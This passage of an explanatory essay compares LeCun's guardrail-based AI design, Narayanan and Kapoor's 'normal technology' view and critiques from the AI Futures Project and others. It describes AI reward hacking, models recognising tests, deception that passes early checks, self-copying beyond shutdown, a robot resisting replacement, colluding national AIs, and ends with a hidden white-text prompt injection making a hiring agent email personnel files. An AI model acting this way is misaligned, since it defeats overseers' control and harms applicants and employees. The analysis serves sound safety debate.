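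The cost of a state *s* has two parts, C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*). The intrinsic cost, IC(*s*), contains the machine's basic drives. LeCun insists that engineers fix it permanently, so that neither learning nor outside interference can change it. TC(*s*) comes from a trainable critic, a network that learns to estimate future intrinsic costs. In the 2024 slides he describes the same idea as a task objective, which measures the machine's distance from its goal, and a guardrail objective, an unchangeable set of terms that ensure safety. The task objective for the tea might give the direct route a cost of 2 and a detour behind the sofa a cost of 5. If the guardrail objective adds 50 for carrying hot liquid past a child, the totals are 52 and 5, and the robot takes the detour.

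LeCun's method for building the world model, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), trains one network to summarise what the machine observes and another to predict the next summary, so the model would not have to predict every pixel. He compares this to the ideal gas law in physics, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. For long tasks the machine would plan at several levels, with guardrails at every level. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top-level plan is to go to the airport and catch a plane, and a lower-level plan covers how to hail a taxi.

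Another module, the configurator, would prepare the others for each task and break large tasks into smaller ones. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to do this.

### Can engineers write limits that hold?

The design has an advantage over current practice. Developers make language models safer largely by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good and bad answers. This makes dangerous answers less likely but doesn't rule them out. In Seoul, LeCun accepted that some prompts get round a language model's safety rules and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain its behaviour completely, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). In his design, a user's request would change the task but not the guardrails. He said that building such systems would not be simple, but that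 engineers could solve the problem.

These guardrails may not be enough. In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, so a guardrail raises the cost of an action without ruling it out. If the engineers had set the cost of passing the child at 2 instead of 50, the direct route would have had a total cost of 4, and the robot would have taken it. They could forbid any risk to a child, but then the robot could never carry tea. LeCun saw part of the problem and warned that complicated adjustments to these weights could make the machine's drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control.

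A fixed rule also depends on parts of the system that aren't fixed. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an analysis on an AI safety forum, points out that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep neural network. A rule against hurting children works only if a network recognises the children. If the robot's perception network mistakes a child under a blanket for a cushion, the rule adds nothing to the cost of stepping there. The planner makes this worse because it searches for plans with a low predicted cost, so it will tend to find cases in which the world model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is harmless.

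The paper includes a shortcut that skips the guardrails. Full planning is slow, so LeCun proposes that the machine first practise a skill by planning, then train a faster network to copy the results, much as a learner driver stops thinking about every gear change. The faster network chooses actions without using the world model or the cost module. Its safety therefore depends on how well it learned, the same weakness LeCun criticizes in fine-tuning. Engineers could run the full check on every action, but that would make the system slower.

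Even a machine that perceived everything correctly would need a good rule, and designers often reward something that only resembles what they want. In 2016 OpenAI's researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored higher than human players. Engineers can fairly easily write a limit against running people over, but a limit against misleading the machine's owner is much harder to write because they would have to define misleading well enough for a machine to calculate it from a predicted state of the world.

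Some of the drives LeCun suggests could add to the difficulty. He proposes a built-in penalty for low energy reserves, and possible rewards for curiosity and for actions that have an observable impact. These drives are sensible for a robot that has to learn, but they also give it reasons to secure a power supply and influence its surroundings. He would balance them with social drives, such as discomfort at human pain. Nobody has shown how to specify such a drive so that a machine relieves the pain instead of, say, keeping people sedated.

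None of this proves that control is impossible. Engineers already use model-predictive control in settings they understand well, such as chemical plants. But it is doubtful that success in a plant with a few hundred known measurements would carry over to a machine that acts anywhere. LeCun's 2022 paper is a position paper with no experimental test of the guardrails, and he warned in it that some flaws might be impossible to fix within the design.

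### What AMI Labs is building

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), where he is executive chairman, to pursue this approach. The Paris company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of more than €3 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FuturePlay Invests in AI Luminary Yann LeCun's "AMI Labs"*. AMI Labs is developing JEPA world models for industry, where a machine that can predict the results of its actions might run equipment or control a robot.

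김 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "차세대 AI는 실세계 이해해야…韓 연구 협력 확장"* that the company wants its systems to plan their own work and use what they have learned to solve new tasks, without separate instruction for each one. The company is some way from that goal. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers by researchers in LeCun's circle supported JEPA's aim but found current world models brittle.

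If AMI Labs succeeds, it will give machines the ability to plan, which LeCun says today's AI lacks. This would weaken his first premise and make instrumental convergence a more practical concern, so the guardrails would have to work by then.

### The jet engine comparison

LeCun says it is too early to ask for proof that advanced AI will be safe. In 2023 he said that nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one yet, and that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In Seoul he added that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He also expects that in the long run AI will help those who defend computer systems more than those who attack them, because defenders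 usually have more resources and can share what they learn more openly.

The comparison with jets is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete safety plan for a machine that doesn't exist. But jets became safe under conditions in which a crash was obvious, investigators could study the wreckage, and airlines could ground other aircraft of the same type. A faulty engine also behaves the same whether or not inspectors are watching. Developers have found that language models can sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety. If a failure let a system copy itself beyond its operators' reach, they might be unable to shut it down.

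LeCun also said in 2023 that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". The switch works if operators notice the danger in time and control every copy. But LeCun also favours open-weight models, which people can run on thousands of separate computers with no common switch. And deciding not to build an unsafe system protects everyone only if all the other developers decide the same.

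The word "gradual" needs a timescale. Aviation engineers had decades to improve the jet, but the jump in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games took only eight months. LeCun's own forecasts don't guarantee AI engineers that much time either. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarised a talk in which he thought human-level AI was possible within five to ten years, probably with a new kind of architecture, although in May 2026 he said it was not coming soon (Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). In October 2025 he told a Seoul audience that language models would be obsolete within five years, as The Financial News (2025) reported. If he is right, engineers will have to start again with a different kind of machine, and some of what they learned from fixing language models will no longer apply.

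LeCun's comparison with jets also conflicts with his demand for permanent guardrails. Engineers made jets safe by changing the design after each failure, but he wants limits that nothing can modify. He could mean that the machine can't change its limits but its makers can release a corrected version. The old version would then have to let people replace it, and the coffee robot had a reason to prevent that.

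### Hinton, Bengio and the Munk Debate

Hinton worries most about machines becoming cleverer than the people in charge. He argues that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will soon find that more control helps with most of them. He also thinks a superintelligence could persuade people not to switch it off. He knows of few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and his usual example is a baby controlling its mother.

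In August 2025 Hinton suggested that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, which has built-in guardrails including submission to humans and empathy. By then both agreed that a safe superintelligence would need the right motives from the start. But Hinton says nobody knows how to instil them, while LeCun considers instilling them a difficult but ordinary engineering problem.

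Bengio accepts that someone may find a safe design, but argues that a single group could still cause a catastrophe by building a powerful system without the guardrails, through carelessness or malice. He also compares an AI under fixed rules to a company under the law, because a company has a financial motive to find loopholes and can often afford better lawyers than the state. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. He and LeCun both want to replace the usual way of building agents, but LeCun would give the machine fixed goals, while Bengio would avoid giving it any.

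LeCun and Bengio debated at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell. LeCun argued for controllable, objective-driven machines. Mitchell doubted that a superintelligent machine could be foolish enough to wipe out humanity while carrying out an ordinary request.

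Mitchell's objection works against stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions. It is weaker against the example of the coffee robot, which could understand that its owner would object. The robot's only goal is to get the coffee, and understanding its owner's wishes does not make them part of that goal.

About two thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and a slightly smaller majority supported it afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because they had changed more minds, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The vote measured persuasion in one hall and is little evidence of how large the risk is.

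### Andrew Ng's version

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a new architecture. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which he considered too distant a problem to work on usefully. He also expects people to get better at controlling AI as they improve it.

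In a small test in 2023, he gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it that humans were the main cause of carbon emissions and asked it to reduce them. He tried many different wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function and proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. The result is evidence against the simplest fear, that a language model will take any instruction literally. It shows less about systems that work unsupervised for days, where the harmful choice may be one small step among thousands and much harder to recognise than a nuclear launch.

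In February 2025, after an international AI summit in Paris, Ng argued in his newsletter that people should speak of "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety". He wrote that safety depends on how people apply a technology and isn't a property of the technology itself. An electric motor, for example, can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The distinction is useful for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it fits an agent less well because an agent, unlike a motor, chooses many of its own steps.

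### Which premises apply to the AI in use today?

Nearly all the general-purpose AI agents now on sale are built around a language model, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. Developers surround these models with filters and limits on what an agent may access, and LeCun blames this year's break-ins by agents on badly built barriers of this kind. Such barriers can prevent a great deal of harm, but they differ from a planner that predicts the consequences of each action and scores them against fixed guardrails. AMI Labs' plans are therefore no evidence that current products are safe.

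The second premise applies less well to language models than to LeCun's design. A machine that learned only from video might pick up no human ambition, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who lie, scheme and cling to power. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that the models mimic behaviour in their training data. The fourth premise, gradual progress, doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but the relevant pace is that of the systems companies are deploying.

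LeCun's confidence about the AI people use now therefore rests mostly on his first premise, that language models are too limited to take over. He also believes that nobody can fully control them by fine-tuning, which poses no risk of takeover while the models are that limited. If language models plateau, researchers will have time to test his guardrails, but if they keep improving, companies will be running very capable systems that, by LeCun's own account, lack the safeguards he considers necessary.

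## Why do Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology?

LeCun's reassurance about today's AI weakens as language models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends much less on what the models can do, because it is about how long people take to put a new technology to use. They made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they are now turning into a book.

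Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to include even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They use the term to describe today's AI as a tool and to predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also use it to argue that people can and should keep control of AI, which they think takes neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

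The name has drawn objections. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but say they added "normal" to contrast their view with that of people who treat AI as a unique case. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, points out that Narayanan himself foresees chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, rejects the label from the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

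In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. Their prediction that AI will spread slowly is harder to separate from their policy advice. They expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals partly because regulators insist on evidence. If a government ignored their advice and abolished those rules, AI might spread faster than they predict.

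### Four stages, each with its own delays

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a scientific idea to an economic effect into four stages. The example in the table comes from slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make AI more capable | A large language model | Computing costs, and a habit of crowding around fashionable ideas |
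| Applications | Developers turn the methods into products | A program for writing code with AI built in | Making a product reliable outside the laboratory |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals make simple apps for themselves | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Organisations, customs and laws adjust | Software tailored to each user becomes common | Reorganisation, regulation and the need for many people to agree |

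The first stage, research, matters least to their case. They give reasons to expect delays in it, such as the decades in which the field neglected neural networks, but say the argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

For the second stage, they compare chess with driving. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because cars can't safely learn by crashing over and over. Even after a product succeeds, regulators can slow its spread. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, but in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash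 far less than humans* (2026).

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project by Lifland's colleague Scott Alexander, sets out the main objections to the essay. Alexander notes that a teenager can learn to drive passably in 10 or 20 hours. He concludes that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs so much data, and that future AI might need far less. This is a good reply about learning, but a car company also has to earn trust. A fault in shared software could endanger far more people than one bad teenage driver because it could affect every car in the fleet, so regulators would have reason to move slowly even if the software learned quickly.

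Adoption takes longer than it appears from the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. An accountant can open a chatbot on the day it is released but still has to find out which parts of a tax return it gets wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of diffusion is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, with machines in the order the work required, and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. The economic historian Paul David found that electric generators were "everywhere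 but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Electrification is only one case, and a factory owner had to buy motors and put up a new building, whereas a law firm can subscribe to a chatbot in minutes. But factories were also slow to electrify because nobody knew the best way to arrange an electric factory until people had tried many ways, and the same is probably true of a law firm or a school that uses AI. Some institutions also change slowly even when everyone can see the harm in waiting. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

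### Why they look for danger in deployment

If AI affects society only after people use it, then its benefits and most of its dangers arise at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of research matters less than other people think, because companies, regulators and users have many chances to intervene between a discovery and its effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor approach loss of control by separating capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. Much of their method comes from ordinary computer security. For example, an assistant that arranges meetings gets access to a calendar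 but not a bank account, and an automatic cut-off stops a system that exceeds set limits.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful for AI of roughly human ability, but says that relying on them against a superintelligence would be like relying on a good password against a national spy agency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI alone will rarely be much more capable than people using AI. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and proposed both as tests.

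There is already some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that charity is a poor test because people often give willingly, so the result doesn't strictly refute their prediction. But it does count against their broader belief that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible.

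### Would a dangerous system fail its early tests?

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misrepresents how organisations adopt technology. They imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Nobody would put it in charge of a steelworks, because a system has to do well in small jobs before anyone gives it larger ones.

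The AI Futures Project replies that careless companies skip the small jobs. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, with an instruction to "avoid political correctness". Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. xAI withdrew Grok, repaired it and soon put it back, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The withdrawal and repair fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the early test took place in public, on one of the most influential websites in the world. Their argument is stronger for hospitals and airlines, which have regulators, than for the boldest technology companies.

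A harder case is a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop pretending, because it would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage, because they can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help catch it.

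They were less confident about such tests in November 2025, when they and three members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They advised people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not to give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. The advice is sensible, but it makes safety depend on restraint by the companies that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 essay that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, and they rely on the consequences of errors, backed by regulation, to restrain them.

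The argument that AI will be adopted slowly does not apply to criminals, who don't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators. A year after the essay appeared, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted its economic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, but was much more worried about AI that helps people attack computers or make biological weapons. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse, they instead argue that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers if governments invest in resilience.

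### What does "speculative" justify?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far "the most speculative of the risks" they discuss. Since every risk is uncertain, they define a speculative risk as one whose true size may be zero, where further research could show whether it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 as an example of uncertainty that more study can remove. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid's course was already set, so the 2% reflected only what astronomers didn't know about its path, and more observations settled the question. Suppose, by contrast, that an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor call this uncertainty stochastic, meaning that it comes mostly from events and decisions that have not happened yet, so more study is unlikely to remove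 it.

The AI Futures Project doubts that the two cases are so different. Someone who knew the entire future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about AI eroding trust in society, even though nobody has a precise model of that.

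The distinction is useful, but AI catastrophe involves both kinds of question. Research into how a certain kind of system works could show whether it tends to resist shutdown, just as telescopes answered the question about the asteroid. But whether a company will release the system anyway depends on choices people have not yet made.

Even when a risk is purely speculative, waiting may not be safe. Astronomers could safely keep measuring YR4 because they expected an answer years before 2032. If the answer would not have come until 2031, and a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid took five years to build, governments would have had to start building it while the chance of impact was still 2%. The decision to wait also depends on how burdensome the precautions are. A patient who may be allergic to penicillin faces a speculative risk in this sense, and a doctor will usually prescribe another antibiotic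 until a test settles the matter, because switching has few drawbacks.

A risk being speculative is a reason to research it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund studies of AI risk, require companies to report failures, and build early-warning systems. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a separate argument about legitimate government, and it would also apply to some risks that aren't speculative.

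Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of weighing such risks, which is to multiply the harm by its probability, so that a 10% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $100,000. Insurers can do this for car crashes because they have records of millions of them, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. The AI Futures Project responds that in the early weeks of COVID-19, some commentators thought a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because it required several unproven assumptions. It warns against treating great uncertainty as proof of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far, since they want defences against many kinds of disaster, but a politician who noticed only the word "speculative" might conclude that AI is safe.

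The comparison with YR4 also leaves out that watching an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas developers learn how a more capable model behaves mainly by building one. Unless smaller models are a reliable guide to larger ones, research to settle whether the risk is zero may therefore create some of that risk.

### Has AI spread slowly?

The figures for 2026 mostly support the prediction of slow diffusion. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of American employees use AI at work every day, while 53% use it at least a few times a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. (McKinsey and the Census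 Bureau survey different companies, which is how the share reporting an effect on profit can be higher than the share using AI.)

Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, most American businesses don't use AI, and about one employee in six uses it daily. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Vinsel (2026) told fellow historians in November that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

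In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor played down a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They pointed out that it took about another year to reach 200 million, and inferred that the early rush had been mostly curiosity. OpenAI has since announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users, and curiosity alone can't explain growth on that scale.

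Their stronger point is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but diffusion depends on how often they use it and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. The two sides can also cite different figures for doctors, because a doctor who tried ChatGPT once may count as a user just like one who consults it about every patient. The AI Futures Project mentions a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

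Software is the clearest exception. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The same is true of the other leading laboratories. Programmers adopted AI quickly because they can test its work immediately and seldom need a regulator's permission. In July 2026, Narayanan accepted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software and AI research, and told an audience of AI researchers that their profession was having to adapt first.

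The AI Futures Project also expects low adoption figures for ordinary businesses, so these figures don't settle the dispute about catastrophe. In the joint statement, both teams agreed that AI would spread gradually until it reached "strong AGI", their term for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and at lower cost. The adoption figures are evidence against the prediction that today's chatbots would transform most workplaces within a year or two.

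### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project is best known for "AI 2027", a scenario it published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In it, AI companies use AI to automate their own research. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence soon follows. In the worst version, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to defend their countries against each other make a deal instead.

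The most serious objection to the essay is that even if hospitals and law firms take decades to adopt AI, an AI laboratory can use a new model on the day its researchers finish it. The laboratory's staff are experts, few regulations apply, and most of the work is done on computers. The AI Futures Project says governments and armed forces could also be important users before most businesses have caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because much of it is secret and needs separate study. That leaves a gap in their argument about arms races, because armed forces buy AI from the same companies that sell it to everyone else.

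Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better research methods don't remove the other delays. Suppose a new kind of medical AI would take 20 years to reach most hospitals, including two years of laboratory research. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall only to 18.2 years, because trials, staff training and changes in the law would take as long as before. They conclude that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove external obstacles by redesigning itself.

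The reply works well for medicine but is weaker for cyberattacks and AI research, where a system could do much of the work inside a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that danger begins with deployment also becomes less clear when a laboratory uses its own unreleased model. Such a model may already be running thousands of experiments and writing the code for its successor.

They think a laboratory would run into obstacles of its own, and there is some evidence for this. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI writes code ten times faster, researchers may spend more of their time waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which one to run. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement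 a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't check either.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which everything changes. The AI Futures Project forecasts a smooth curve too, but one that becomes very steep. Institutions that need ten years to adapt would be in trouble with either a steep curve or a sudden jump.

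### Where the two teams agree

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for a position halfway between the two teams, as many readers have, because the teams disagree about what causes change as well as about dates. When the AI Futures Project asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, since they think the outcome depends on political choices that nobody can forecast. Critics find this evasive, but Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that detailed dates haven't held up well. By the time of the joint statement, Lifland's middle estimate for strong AGI had moved from 2031 to 2035, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to 2030.

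The two teams still agreed on much in that statement, including that AI could match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra's high scores on that test therefore shouldn't surprise either team. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in their guide that people shouldn't doubt their framework because of a new breakthrough or believe it because of a disappointing model.

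Some of the forecasts the two teams shared were too cautious. Both wrote that AI would not be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues reported mounting evidence that AI agents could work with little or no help on certain tasks "for very long periods of time". The teams also thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the work, so it wasn't fully independent, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

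These mistakes are about what AI can do, while the normal-technology view is mainly about how fast society changes as a result. A mathematician can use a proof the day after a computer checks it, but a new drug still needs years of trials. The mistakes matter more for Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety, because the two expected people to stay in control partly by supervising systems that could not work alone for long.

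Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the joint statement that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They think this is unlikely because they expect a system to need long experience of the real world before it can match people at everything. They had already conceded in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" such a break occurs, and said he wasn't very worried about it. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several outside systems, he and Kapoor revised parts of their position.

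## How does research on present harms differ from research on catastrophic risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor look for danger in how people use AI. Researchers who study present harms have worked that way for years. They pick a system that a company or government already runs and find out whom it has harmed. Before anyone releases a more capable system, researchers who study catastrophic risk try to find out what it could do.

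| | Harm-focused agenda | Risk-focused agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records of what a system did to people, such as error rates, complaints and court documents | Tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and arguments about what stronger models would do |
| Who suffers | Identifiable people, often from groups that already face discrimination | A whole society, or everyone |
| Period | The present and recent past | The next few years or decades |
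| Methods | Audits, field studies, lawsuits | Capability tests, simulated attacks, threat models |
| Usual remedies | Repair or withdrawal, compensation, disclosure, legal liability | Safeguards, limits on access, tests before release, sometimes a delay or a ban |

These differences are tendencies, and some subjects fall under both kinds of research. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) names data centres and AI weapons as harms that talk of an apocalypse leaves out. AI weapons already kill identifiable people, but a war fought with them could also be a catastrophe.

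### How each side gathers evidence

The best-known audit of an AI product is "Gender Shades", which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries and used them to test three companies' programs for telling men from women. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

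Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to hold AI companies to account, and Buolamwini repeated the test. The three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon, which the first audit hadn't covered, had a 31% error rate for the same group. Public audits can evidently improve the products they cover, but they do little for the customers of unaudited companies.

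An audit of photographs can't show what happens when a police officer relies on the program, so other researchers do field studies, in which they watch people use a system at work. Lawsuits add a third kind of evidence because a court can order a company to hand over records that no outside researcher could get.

Risk-focused researchers can't collect records of a disaster that hasn't happened, so they test models for warning signs. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes several of these researchers' methods. A capability test might check whether a model can give usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A threat model describes an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and a "red team" then acts as that attacker.

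A harder problem is how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Researchers have proposed testing solutions by "sandwiching", which means choosing a task where the model's ability lies between that of a supervisor and that of an expert. For example, a model might know more medicine than a first-year student but less than a consultant:

1. The student asks the model to diagnose a patient.
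2. A second copy of the model challenges the diagnosis, and the first copy defends it.
3. The student decides which copy won the debate, and uses the verdict to correct the model.
4. The consultant checks whether the corrected diagnoses are right.

If the student's supervision produces good diagnoses, the method might also work where no human expert exists, but that is an assumption. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that anyone who justifies work on present models as protection against future ones must also assume that the two will be similar enough for the lessons to carry over.

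Audits have a milder version of the same problem, because a company may replace the model the month after researchers test it. Small changes to a test can also alter the result. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked LaMDA, a Google language model, almost identical questions about family using the words "important", "not important" and "unimportant", and got different answers. She recommends asking each question in many ways and reporting the whole spread of answers, which would be good practice in either kind of research.

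### One hiring agent, two investigations

Suppose a supermarket chain gives an AI agent 10,000 applications for store manager jobs. The agent reads each CV, emails the applicant questions, scores the application and books interviews with the best candidates. The chain and all the figures about it are invented.

An auditor focused on present harms would first count how many men and women get interviews. The agent invites 1,200 of the 6,000 men (20%) and 520 of the 4,000 women (13%), so the women's rate is 0.65 times the men's. American regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

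The men might score higher because they have more experience, so the auditor submits pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name. If the scores match, the names aren't causing the gap, and she looks for something else that differs between the groups. She finds that the agent marks down career breaks, which more of the women have taken.

The chain could defend this if people who have taken breaks make worse managers. It can't tell from its own records, which show only how well the people it hired performed. It could find out by interviewing a small random sample of applicants whatever their scores, hiring the good ones and comparing their later performance. The auditor would also talk to people the agent rejected. Some might have missed a 24-hour deadline for answering its emails because they were in hospital, which no analysis of CVs would reveal.

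In her report, she would probably recommend that the chain stop penalising career breaks, tell applicants that software scores them, and let them ask for a person to review their applications. If the scores predicted nothing, she would recommend withdrawing the agent. Applicants could also sue. Derek Mobley blames screening tools from the software company Workday for his repeated rejections, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue an age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40.

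A risk-focused researcher would start with what the agent can do. It reads documents written by strangers, sends emails and can open the chain's personnel files. In her threat model, an applicant who wants employees' bank details hides an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the agent to email him the files. When a red team tries this, the agent follows the instruction 3% of the time. If ten real applicants each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

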